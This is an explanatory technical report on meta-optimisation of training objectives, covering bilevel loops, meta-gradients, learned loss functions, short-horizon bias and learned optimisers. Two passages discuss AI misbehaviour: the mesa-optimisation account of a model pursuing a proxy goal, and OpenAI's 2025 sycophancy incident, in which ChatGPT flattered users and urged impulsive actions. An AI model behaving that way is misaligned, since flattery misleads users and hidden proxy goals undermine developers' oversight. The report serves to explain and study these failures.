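# Meta-optimisation of training objectives: how it works, how it overfits and what risks it brings

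## Inner loops, outer loops and the objectives they optimise

Meta-optimisation in machine learning means using one optimisation process to improve another. An ordinary training run adjusts a model until it scores well on some objective. Meta-optimisation adds a second process that adjusts the training run's settings, its objective, or the rule it uses to change the model. The training run is the inner loop, the process around it is the outer loop, and the whole arrangement is often called "learning to learn".

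A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss function, which compares the network's outputs with the right answers and returns a single number that is lower when the outputs are better. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and then moves all the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Developers usually split their data into three sets. They use the training data to compute the gradients, and the validation data, which are kept out of the gradient steps, to compare different versions of the model. They use the test data only at the end, to measure performance on data that influenced no earlier choice.

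Gradient steps do not set hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the number of layers or the strength of a penalty on large parameters. These can matter as much as the choice of model. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, recount an experiment on telling positive from negative product reviews. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, reached 91.56% accuracy once an automatic search had set its hyperparameters. One convolutional neural network, then the state of the art, reached 91.58% and another 92.22%. They also note that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, depended critically on a second program that tuned its hyperparameters.

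### The two-level problem

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $\varphi$ for the meta-parameters, which are whatever the outer loop adjusts. On task $i$, the inner loop takes $K$ gradient steps:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L_\varphi(\theta_k;\, D_i^{\text{train}}), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The outer loop looks for the $\varphi$ that makes the results of those steps as good as possible:

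$$\min_\varphi \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L^{\text{outer}}\big(\theta_K^{(i)}(\varphi);\, D_i^{\text{val}}\big)$$

The first line finds the downhill direction of the loss on the training data at the current parameters, takes a step that way, and repeats this $K$ times, where $K$ is the horizon. The subscript on $L_\varphi$ shows that the loss depends on the meta-parameters. The second line picks the meta-parameters whose trained models have the lowest outer loss on validation data, averaged over $M$ tasks. The outer loop sets $\varphi$, and the inner loop cannot change it.

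A task here is a dataset together with a loss, as defined in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020). The $M$ tasks in the sum are the meta-training tasks. Afterwards the developers freeze $\varphi$ and test whether it carries over by running the inner loop on meta-test tasks, which were not used to choose it. The formulation also works with a single task, whose data the developers split into training and validation parts.

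In a toy case, a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. The training answers average 3 and the validation answers average 2. Leaving out a constant, the inner loss is $(\theta - 3)^2 + \varphi\theta^2$, where $\varphi \ge 0$ is the strength of a penalty that pulls $\theta$ towards zero. Full training ends at $\theta = 3/(1+\varphi)$. The outer loss is $(\theta - 2)^2$, so the outer loop settles on $\varphi = 0.5$, which brings $\theta$ to 2. If the outer loop scored $\varphi$ on the training answers, it would choose $\varphi = 0$, because any penalty moves $\theta$ away from 3. The outer loop therefore needs its own data. Without them, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, it would pick settings that overfit the training loss.

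The best $\varphi$ also depends on the horizon. If the same model starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches only $\theta = 1.08 - 0.12\varphi$. This is well short of 2, and the penalty slows progress towards it, so the best choice is now $\varphi = 0$, even though the data and the outer loss are the same.

Outer loops use short horizons because each candidate $\varphi$ requires a training run. The 2024 survey by Franceschi and colleagues gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard image network, which takes more than two hours to train on a small image dataset on one rented cloud machine. Training with fifty candidates, one after another, would take over four days. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) proves that as $K$ grows, the best $\varphi$ for the $K$-step problem approaches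 the best $\varphi$ for fully trained models. The proof assumes, among other things, that the inner loss has a single lowest point for each $\varphi$. Deep networks generally violate this assumption because their loss has many low points, and gradient descent can end in one that scores worse on the outer objective than another that fits the training data equally well.

### What the outer loop can adjust

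The simplest $\varphi$ is one number, such as the learning rate. A slightly larger $\varphi$ is a handful of numbers, such as penalty strengths or the weights of several losses in the total. Outer loops that work by trial and error mostly stay in this range. Franceschi and colleagues (2018) put the practical limit at a few dozen hyperparameters for random search and a few hundred for Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Meta-gradients, the derivatives of the outer objective taken back through the inner training steps, raise the limit to roughly as many hyperparameters as the model has parameters.

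The outer loop can learn an entire loss function as $\varphi$. It might train a small network that takes the model's predictions and the right answers and outputs the loss for the inner loop to minimise, or it might search over formulas. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) argues for learning the loss because standard losses are designed for broad classes of tasks, while a practitioner usually cares about one task, and this generality reduces performance.

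The update rule can also be tuned. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the step $-\alpha\nabla L$ with the output of a small recurrent network, whose parameters then serve as $\varphi$. They meta-trained it on a network for recognising handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 20 units. The learned optimiser beat the standard ones on that network and on networks with 40 units or two layers, but it failed when they swapped the units' activation function for another common one. Developers now use much harder meta-tests. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) presents an optimiser with 37,389 parameters, meta-trained on four small pairs of network and dataset. Its developers then ran it without further tuning on language models, vision transformers and graph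 networks, architectures absent from its meta-training.

Hospedales and colleagues list many more candidates for $\varphi$, including the initial parameters, the network's architecture, and the order of the training examples. The training data can also be $\varphi$. In dataset distillation, the outer loop produces a few artificial images so that a model trained on them for a few gradient steps works on real images.

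Program code is the most open-ended choice. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced a loop in which a language model reads a training script, proposes a change and runs the changed script for a fixed time. The loop keeps the change only if the validation loss falls. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) add another loop, in which the same language model rewrites the code that runs the search. They call Karpathy's loop the inner loop, but ordinary training already runs inside it, so their own loop is a third level. A script has no derivative, so these systems solve the two-level problem only loosely, by trying changes and keeping those that score better.

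### Names and origins

Three overlapping research fields study this problem. Hyperparameter optimisation usually means tuning a modest number of settings for one task. Li and Malik (2017) point out in *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* that a new task then generally requires a new search, whereas a learned optimiser has to work on tasks it was not tuned for. Meta-learning usually refers to learning something that must carry over to new tasks in this way. Franceschi and colleagues (2018) describe both fields with the same mathematics but distinguish them by their intended product, which is a good trained model in hyperparameter optimisation and $\varphi$ itself in meta-learning. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is the broadest label and includes data cleaning and the choice of algorithm.

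What counts as meta-learning is partly a matter of convention. Hospedales and colleagues include gradient-based hyperparameter tuning but exclude random search and Bayesian optimisation, though they concede that random search could fit their general definition. This distinction matters little for overfitting or safety, since random search can exploit a flawed validation score just as a meta-gradient can.

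The idea of learning to learn goes back to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis proposed systems that apply their learning strategies to themselves. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worked on learned rules for updating neural networks in the 1990s, and by 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and others were training one network to act as the learning algorithm for another. The current wave of learned optimisers dates from 2016, when Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network and Li and Malik separately developed a framework based on reinforcement learning (training by reward). AutoML has separate origins in the problem of selecting an algorithm automatically, which computer scientists posed in the 1970s. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) showed that one automatic search could choose both the algorithm and its settings, across 27 basic classifiers and a dozen ways of combining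 them. The modern use of the name AutoML arguably comes from a 2014 workshop, according to *AutonoML* (2020).

### Four objectives

A system with an outer loop involves four objectives, of which only the second and third are written down. The first is the designer's intention, which is what the people who built the system want from it. The second is the outer objective, the score by which the outer loop chooses $\varphi$, and it only approximates that intention. The third is the inner objective, the loss or reward that drives the training steps. The fourth is whatever the trained model ends up pursuing, if it pursues anything.

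The inner and outer objectives often differ on purpose. The designers of a classifier may care about its error rate, the share of answers it gets wrong. But a tiny change in a parameter usually flips no answers, so the error rate's gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which also penalises right answers given with low confidence. Minimising the substitute may not minimise the error rate. Raymond plots both for a simple logistic regression, and their lowest points fall at different parameter values.

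The objective that the trained model pursues is harder to identify, because training scores may not reveal it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward in these mazes, but they behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. The question of what the model pursues is more definite if the model is a mesa-optimiser, meaning that it runs its own search for outputs that score well on some objective.

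Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the programmers' intention and the training objective the "outer alignment" problem, and the gap between the training objective and a mesa-optimiser's objective the "inner alignment" problem. Despite the similar names, neither term refers to an outer loop, and both problems can arise in a system that has only ordinary training. An outer loop adds one more objective to the chain.

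OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that shows all four objectives in an everyday product. OpenAI intended the assistant to be useful to people and to follow the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The inner objective was a weighted mix of reward signals, and reinforcement learning made responses that scored well on the mix more likely. For this update, the developers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

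The outer loop was slow and carried out largely by people. Staff tested many small changes to the training process, combined them into one model and decided whether to release it. The outer objective was in effect the evidence they used to decide, which came partly from evaluation datasets, which OpenAI treated as a proxy for usefulness, and partly from A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The evaluation results looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, OpenAI released it because of the good evaluation and A/B test results.

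The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the notation above, the developers had changed $\varphi$, the make-up of the reward, in a way that was an improvement by the outer objective but not by what they intended. The model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it was pursuing approval in any strict sense.

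Thumbs-up ratings served as a proxy for usefulness inside the training run, and a favourable trial served as one outside it. The two-level problem itself has other proxies: validation data for the data a model will later be used on, $K$ steps for a full training run, and the meta-training tasks for every later task. This report examines what can go wrong with each proxy and how strong the evidence is that it does.

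## Learning a loss function by differentiating through training

A learned loss function usually has far too many parameters to tune by trial and error. A small loss network with two hidden layers of 40 units has 1,600 weights between those layers alone. Changing each of these weights slightly and retraining would take 1,600 runs for a single outer update. The meta-gradient gives the effect of every weight on the outer objective at once, using a small multiple of the compute of one run.

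### The meta-gradient

With one inner step, the trained parameters are $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\varphi(\theta_0)$. The starting point $\theta_0$ does not depend on $\varphi$, so $\varphi$ can affect the outer loss only by changing the inner gradient. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL^{\text{outer}}}{d\varphi} = \left(\frac{d\theta_1}{d\varphi}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\theta L^{\text{outer}}(\theta_1), \qquad \frac{d\theta_1}{d\varphi} = -\alpha \, \frac{\partial^2 L_\varphi(\theta_0)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\varphi}$$

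The second derivative on the right measures how much the inner gradient changes when $\varphi$ changes. Multiplied by $-\alpha$, it gives how a small change in $\varphi$ would have moved the trained parameters. The outer gradient $\nabla_\theta L^{\text{outer}}$ then shows whether that move would have reduced the outer loss.

With more steps, $\varphi$ affects each new set of parameters in two ways. It changes the gradient for the current step, and it has already changed the point from which the step starts. Write $J_k$ for $d\theta_k/d\varphi$, $H_k$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss with respect to $\theta$ (the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction), and $M_k$ for the mixed derivative above, both taken at $\theta_k$. Then $J_0 = 0$ and

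$$J_{k+1} = (I - \alpha H_k)\, J_k - \alpha M_k$$

Applying this $K$ times gives

$$J_K = -\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \alpha H_{K-1}) \cdots (I - \alpha H_{k+1})\, M_k$$

Each term is the effect of $\varphi$ on one step, carried forward through all the later steps. The meta-gradient is $J_K^{\top} \nabla_\theta L^{\text{outer}}(\theta_K)$.

One of the two ways to compute it is forward mode, which updates $J_k$ alongside training. Forward mode needs no record of earlier steps, but $J_k$ has one column for every meta-parameter, each as long as $\theta$. With a single learning rate, this adds only one vector, which is why Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) used forward mode in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. A loss network would require as much memory as thousands of copies of the model.

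Reverse mode handles any number of meta-parameters in one backward pass. It runs all $K$ training steps, then works backwards through them, using the parameters from each step. Memory therefore grows in proportion to $K$. Saving a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes per step, so 10,000 steps take 40 gigabytes, before counting the intermediate values inside the network. Neither mode has to build the full Hessian, because software can compute its product with a vector using about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Time also grows with $K$, and the outer loop may need thousands of meta-gradients.

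A third method, implicit differentiation, avoids storing the training history by assuming that training has converged. At a minimum the inner gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition gives $J = -H^{-1}M$, which depends only on the final parameters. Memory use therefore does not grow with $K$, but the result is accurate only to the extent that training has converged.

### A worked example

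Take a model with one parameter that starts at $\theta = 0$, an inner loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \varphi)^2$, a step size of 0.5 and an outer loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$. The inner loss pulls $\theta$ towards $\varphi$, and the outer loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$. Each step takes $\theta$ half of the remaining way to $\varphi$, so after $k$ steps

$$\theta_k = \varphi\,(1 - 0.5^k)$$

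The recursion gives the same meta-gradient. With $H = 1$ and $M = -1$, it becomes $J_{k+1} = 0.5 J_k + 0.5$, so $J_k = 1 - 0.5^k$ and the meta-gradient is $(\theta_k - 2)(1 - 0.5^k)$.

Suppose the outer loop uses a horizon of one step and starts at $\varphi = 2$, the right value for full training. One step takes $\theta$ only to 1, so the meta-gradient is $(1 - 2) \times 0.5 = -0.5$. The outer loop therefore raises $\varphi$ until $\theta_1 = 2$, which happens at $\varphi = 4$. For a horizon of $k$ steps, the best choice is $\varphi = 2/(1 - 0.5^k)$.

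| Horizon | Best $\varphi$ | Outer loss at the horizon | Outer loss after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 steps | 2.67 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 5 steps | 2.06 | 0 | 0.002 |
| No limit | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With $\varphi = 4$, the first step moves $\theta$ to exactly 2. The second moves it to 3, and training to convergence moves it to 4, where the outer loss is 2, the same as at $\theta = 0$ before any training. This happens even though $\varphi = 4$ is the exact solution to the one-step problem. The learned loss compensates for too little training by aiming past the target, so further training moves $\theta$ beyond the target and raises the outer loss.

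### Networks as loss functions

In *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) used this derivative to train a neural network as a loss function. For ordinary prediction tasks, the loss network takes the prediction and the correct answer as inputs. For reinforcement learning, it takes the states visited, the actions taken, the probabilities the model gave those actions, and information about the task, such as the goal's location. In most of their experiments, the loss network had two hidden layers of 40 units each.

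Meta-training starts with random parameters for both the model and the loss network. The model takes a gradient step on the learned loss. An ordinary loss, such as squared error, then scores the updated model, and the meta-gradient of that score updates the loss network. The researchers found that updating the loss network after every inner step worked better than differentiating through several steps at once. They let the model keep training for some number of steps before resetting it.

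They tested the method on fitting sine curves and classifying handwritten digits, meta-training on one task and testing on others. In both cases, a model trained on the learned loss improved faster than one trained on the standard loss. On two simulated control tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a four-legged walker, training with the learned loss took on average a fifth of the samples that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, needed to reach 80% of task performance. A loss meta-trained with a two-layer model also worked for models with different numbers of layers.

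The outer objective can use information that is unavailable to the inner loop. In one demonstration, the task was to recover the frequency of a sine wave from data by fitting the model $\sin(\omega x)$. Squared error, plotted against $\omega$, has many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. During meta-training, the researchers scored $\omega$ by its distance from the true frequency. The resulting loss takes only data points and predictions as input, but its plot against $\omega$ is a single bowl. In a similar experiment, a car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the researchers supplied intermediate goals during meta-training only. In new runs, the car climbed the hill when trained with the resulting loss, but not when trained with a loss learned without the intermediate goals.

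The sine and digit experiments fixed the learning rate at 0.001 for both losses, which weakens the comparison. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its gradient by ten, so a learned loss can do better just by outputting larger numbers, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

### Formulas as loss functions

A loss network is hard to inspect, and its designers have to fix its shape in advance. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced EvoMAL, which searches over formulas instead. An evolutionary stage finds a formula's structure, and a gradient stage tunes its coefficients.

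EvoMAL's evolutionary stage begins with 25 random formulas built from twelve operations, such as addition, logarithm and square root, applied to the prediction, the right answer and the constants 1 and −1. In each of 50 generations, EvoMAL recombines and mutates the better formulas. Before scoring a formula, it attaches a weight, initially close to 1, to every connection between the formula's operations and runs 250 steps of meta-gradient descent on the weights. One inner step per meta-gradient was usually enough. EvoMAL then trains a model on the refined loss for 500 steps and uses the model's error rate as the formula's score. Filters discard duplicates and obviously bad candidates, so only about a quarter of each generation goes through this lengthy test.

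The table shows average test error, in per cent, over five runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the CIFAR datasets contain small photographs in 10 or 100 classes. The "network loss" column shows results for the method of Bechtle and colleagues, and the "formula only" column shows results without the gradient stage.

| Dataset and model | Cross-entropy | Network loss | Formula only | EvoMAL |
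|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.03 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 15.44 | 14.50 | 15.06 | 14.37 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.58 | 5.84 | 8.18 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 22.93 | 22.99 | 33.82 | 22.76 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 25.27 | 27.92 | 27.47 | 26.64 |

The gradient stage is clearly needed, since without it the evolved formulas sometimes do much worse than cross-entropy. EvoMAL beats cross-entropy on the easier datasets, but its gains on CIFAR-100 are small or negative, and losses learned on CIFAR-10 did not always keep their advantage when used on CIFAR-100. EvoMAL is also slow. Its search for a CIFAR-10 WideResNet took 67 hours on one graphics card, compared with 38 minutes for the network loss. An earlier method that used evolution to find both the formulas and their coefficients needed about 171 days of graphics-card time on a smaller network.

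Raymond and colleagues plotted the learned classification losses against the probability that the model gives the right answer. Some look like cross-entropy, falling steeply at first and levelling off as the model becomes more confident. Others resemble focal loss, a hand-designed variant that is nearly flat for confident right answers and very high for confident wrong ones, so that training concentrates on the hard examples. A third group turns upwards at the end, penalising a very confident right answer more than a slightly less confident one. This discourages overconfidence, much as label smoothing, a standard technique, does by training on targets just short of certainty. Raymond later turned the pattern into a faster, hand-written form of label smoothing that can be used without the outer loop.

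The losses for predicting numbers often contain a square root, which flattens their curves as the error grows and so reduces the influence of outliers. One is squared error with the target value limited to the range −1 to 1. Simple formulas generally did better than complicated ones.

It is less clear why the discovered losses help. A flatter loss surface, which some researchers associate with good performance on new data, does not explain every case. EvoMAL's losses improved both a CIFAR-10 network and AlexNet, but they gave a flatter surface than cross-entropy for the first and a sharper one for AlexNet. Raymond and colleagues also tested whether the hidden change in learning rate explained the improvement, by retraining one network with both losses at a range of learning rates. EvoMAL's advantage was inflated when the rate was too low, and it shrank near the best rate but did not disappear.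 Earlier work had reported accuracy gains of up to 5% from learned losses. Raymond and colleagues could not match those gains after tuning the baseline's learning rate and training length, and they attribute part of them to hidden tuning.

Their results also show a hint of the problem in the worked example. They say that preliminary experiments showed little bias from the 500-step test, but for two CIFAR-10 networks, EvoMAL's losses scored far better than rival methods' after 500 steps and only marginally better after full training. They suspect that some losses raised the effective learning rate, which speeds up early progress without necessarily improving the finished model.

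### How short horizons distort the learning rate

Wu and colleagues studied this problem and called it short-horizon bias. In their experiments, the bias lowered the learning rate because of noise in the gradients. Training usually computes each gradient on a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, so every step is partly random.

Their toy model is a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point shifts at random on every step:

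$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the steepness of the bowl in direction $i$, and $c_i$ is a random number with a fixed average. The objective is the loss averaged over this randomness, which has one part due to distance from the true minimum and another due to random bouncing around it. In steep directions, a high learning rate makes the parameters bounce widely, so cutting the rate lowers the loss at once. In shallow directions, the gradient is small, and a low rate leaves the parameters almost stationary, far from the minimum. An outer loop that measures the loss after only one step captures the immediate gain from cutting the rate but almost none of the later harm from slow progress in shallow directions.

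The researchers compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries part of each step into the next) on a 1,000-dimensional version of the problem. After 250 steps, a schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to lower it. The best constant settings reached 42.19, and a schedule that made the best possible choice for each next step did worse, at 63.86.

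This result requires both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions. When the researchers removed the noise, the one-step schedule matched the optimised one. They also proved that, without momentum, the one-step choice of learning rate is optimal if there is only one direction, or if every direction has the same steepness and noise. Neural network training usually has noise and directions that vary widely in steepness.

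They then tuned a decaying learning rate, $\alpha_t = \alpha_0/(1 + t/5000)^\beta$, for a small network trained on handwritten digits, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The chosen $\beta$, which controls how fast the rate decays, was more than a hundred times larger for the shortest horizon than for the longest. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned over 100 steps gave a training loss over a thousand times higher than the one tuned over 20,000. Error rates differed less, but even the 1,000-step schedule gave a noticeably worse test error.

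Adjusting the learning rate during training did not help. With a lookahead of five steps, the rate quickly fell to very small values and progress slowed, on both digits and photographs. When the researchers tried to remove the noise by using the same mini-batch for the whole lookahead, the rate rose until training became unstable.

In early trials, a poorly tuned outer optimiser sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to train well. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on this, because a better outer optimiser would then produce worse models. The same is true in the worked example, where stopping the outer loop early, at $\varphi = 3$, gives a better loss function for full training than continuing until $\varphi = 4$.

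### Which settings are at risk

The bias may matter less for other meta-parameters. Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* that researchers have mainly observed it in settings such as the learning rate, which control how fast training approaches its end point but don't change that point. Penalties on large parameters and changes to the training data do move the end point, and earlier work that tuned them over short horizons reported no significant bias.

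The worked example shows that this is not a general rule. In that example, $\varphi$ only sets the end point of training, yet a one-step horizon doubles it. If $\varphi$ is fixed at 2 and the step size is tuned instead, a step size of 1 takes $\theta$ to 2 in one step and keeps it there, so the one-step choice is right at every horizon. With a single direction and no noise, the short horizon therefore biases the end point but not the learning rate.

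But Raghu and colleagues also rely on a second condition. Their method tunes pre-training, in which a model learns from a large dataset before developers adapt it to a smaller one (fine-tuning). The method does not reset the model after each outer update. Training continues from the current parameters, ideally after a warm-up period, so the model should stay close to convergence while the meta-parameters change slowly.

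This does remove the bias from the worked example. Suppose $\theta$ takes one step on the inner loss, $\varphi$ moves slightly along the one-step meta-gradient, and the process repeats without resetting $\theta$ to 0. It can settle only when $\theta$ stops moving, which requires $\theta = \varphi$, and the meta-gradient is zero, which requires $\theta = 2$. It therefore ends at $\varphi = 2$, although it never differentiates through more than one step. The bias disappears because $\theta$ keeps training, so the outer loop no longer has to compensate for a model that has barely begun to learn.

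Raghu and colleagues tested how much accuracy their approximations lost on a task where the fine-tuning images were digits rotated by about 90 degrees. The meta-parameter, which started at 45 degrees, was the average rotation applied to the pre-training images. They compared their method with exact differentiation through 500 pre-training and 500 fine-tuning steps, a computation that nearly filled their graphics card's memory.

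| Method | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation left at 45 degrees | 80.1% | – |
| Exact differentiation, limited time | 83.4% | about 30 minutes |
| Approximate method | 87.6% | about 30 minutes |
| Exact differentiation, full time | 88.0% | about 20 hours |
| Rotation set to the ideal value | 88.3% | – |

The approximate method used implicit differentiation for pre-training and a single differentiated step for fine-tuning. It scored 0.4 percentage points lower than the exact version but took one-fortieth of the time. This is good evidence that the approximation works in one smooth setting on an easy task, with a reference run of only 1,000 steps. In a larger experiment, the method learned weights for 5,000 pre-training tasks about protein functions, which raised the average score on the fine-tuning tasks from 74.7 to 78.6, where random guessing gets 50. This shows that the method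 is useful, but not that its results are free of bias, because nobody could run the exact version for comparison.

A learned loss can suffer from both problems, because it changes where training ends up and its scale sets an effective learning rate. Bechtle and colleagues let the model continue training for a while between resets, which should help with the end point. This does not address the noise that Wu and colleagues identified, since the learning rate also fell in Wu's runs with continued training.

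### Truncation and unstable long runs

An outer loop can also run training for a long time but differentiate through only the last few steps. This is called truncation, and it saves memory without shortening the run. In the worked example, differentiating through only the last of many steps gives $J = 0.5$ instead of nearly 1. This is harmless because the meta-gradient is half as large but still zero at the right $\varphi$.

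With many parameters, truncation changes the direction of the meta-gradient as well as its size. If $\varphi$ shifts the end point in a direction of steepness $h$, differentiating through the last $w$ steps captures a share $1 - (1 - \alpha h)^w$ of that shift's effect on the meta-gradient. With ten steps, this share is 99.9% in a steep direction where $\alpha h = 0.5$ and under 10% in a shallow one where $\alpha h = 0.01$. If no $\varphi$ is best in every direction, truncation will therefore bias the outer loop towards a $\varphi$ that works well in the steep ones.

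Longer windows reduce this error in the simple case but introduce another problem. The formula for $J_K$ multiplies together a factor of $I - \alpha H$ for every later step. In the worked example the factor is 0.5, so the effects of early steps fade. If the step size were 2.5, the factor would be −1.5, and after 50 steps $J$ would be about −638 million. In a deep network the factors change from step to step, and effects grow in some directions while shrinking in others. Two nearly identical values of $\varphi$ can then produce very different models. The outer loss becomes a jagged function of $\varphi$, and its exact slope at one point is a poor guide to where the good values are.

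In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) examined this choice between bias (being wrong on average) and variance (being unreliable from one estimate to the next) in reinforcement learning. There, $\varphi$ also changes the data, because a different update produces a different agent, which then collects different experience. An exact meta-gradient needs an extra term for this effect, which most algorithms leave out. In their tests, including the term led the outer loop to better solutions but increased the variance, especially when each inner update used more data. They also point out that, with truncation, a longer window is not guaranteed to reduce bias.

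Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through training. They add random noise to $\varphi$, run the inner loop, and move $\varphi$ towards the noisy versions that scored well. This estimates the slope of the outer loss averaged over nearby values of $\varphi$, which smooths out the jagged surface. It needs no stored history, but the number of runs required grows with the number of meta-parameters. Vuorio and colleagues found that the variance of the fully corrected meta-gradient could exceed that of evolution strategies. None of the methods they tried was good enough to train a complex set of meta-parameters over long runs. Researchers have nonetheless used truncated meta-gradients to discover whole reinforcement learning rules.

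### Training learned optimisers over longer runs

Learned optimisers face the same problem, because people want to use them for tens of thousands of steps. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of evolution strategies that evaluates training in segments of 50 steps. It carries the model's state and the accumulated noise from one segment to the next, so later results still count towards earlier changes. This removes the truncation bias from the estimate of the smoothed slope, but the length of each run still has to be chosen.

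Existing methods draw run lengths at random and start every run from an untrained model. Few runs reach the late steps, so the optimiser trains mostly on early ones, which it already handles well. The new method, ELO, saves the model at the point in a run where its loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed, and starts 80% of new runs from a saved model. In a test, raising this share from 10% to 90% increased the latest step reached in meta-training from about 5,000 to about 91,000.

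Resuming alone made meta-training unstable, because the learned optimiser started from the hardest points before it had learned to take sensible steps. ELO therefore begins by training it to imitate a hand-designed optimiser, which at first makes all the updates. The learned optimiser is scored on how closely it matches the direction and size of those updates. It then gradually takes over all the updates, and its score shifts to the loss on the task.

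Huang and colleagues meta-trained on four sets of 8-by-8-pixel images with a single small network. Meta-training took under seven hours on one graphics card. They used the resulting optimisers for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one image model, a simple learned optimiser reached 32.1% accuracy with the old meta-training and 75.2% with ELO, while AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser, reached 74.0%. Celo2, a more recent learned optimiser, improved much less, from 75.9% to 76.4%. With ELO, Celo2 also beat AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better on a model of 1.3 billion parameters.

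Longer runs account for only part of these gains. Imitation without resuming already gave a substantial improvement, and resuming added to it, with the lead widening later in training. The comparison at 124 million parameters is not an independent test, because the researchers chose the 80% figure by its results on that same task. In an earlier check that used less compute, a 10,000-step run on a small image network, resuming only 10% of the time had worked best. The language model trained for about 19,000 steps and did better with more resuming. The two tasks differ in more than length, but if the researchers had relied on the short check, they would have reduced their use of the part of the method meant for long runs.

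## Learning the update rule of a reinforcement learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, such as a video game, at each step and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a high return, which adds up all later rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 so that distant rewards count for less:

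$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Most agents also learn a value function, $v(s)$, which predicts the return from each state. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state.

Gradient descent can't optimise the return directly, because the rewards come from the environment rather than from a differentiable formula. An algorithm can estimate the gradient by trial, raising the probability of actions that preceded high returns, but this estimate is very noisy over long episodes. Practical algorithms therefore train on substitutes for the return. Temporal-difference learning, for example, moves $v(S_t)$ towards the target $R_{t+1} + \gamma v(S_{t+1})$, which replaces all the rewards after the first with the agent's prediction of them. Using one prediction to train another is called bootstrapping. Q-learning has a slightly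 different target, and other methods collect several rewards before they bootstrap.

Human experts chose each of these targets, and the algorithms are often otherwise similar. The target is therefore an obvious thing for an outer loop to tune, since the loop can score each candidate target by the return it stands in for.

### An objective learned during a single run

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRODO, which replaces the target with the output of a neural network, $g_\varphi(\tau)$, computed from a stretch of the agent's experience $\tau$. The agent takes several gradient steps towards this target. A standard hand-designed loss then scores the updated agent on fresh experience, and the meta-gradient from the previous section adjusts $\varphi$. FRODO trains one agent on one game and changes the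 objective as the agent learns. It produces a trained agent, so it is closer to hyperparameter optimisation than to meta-learning.

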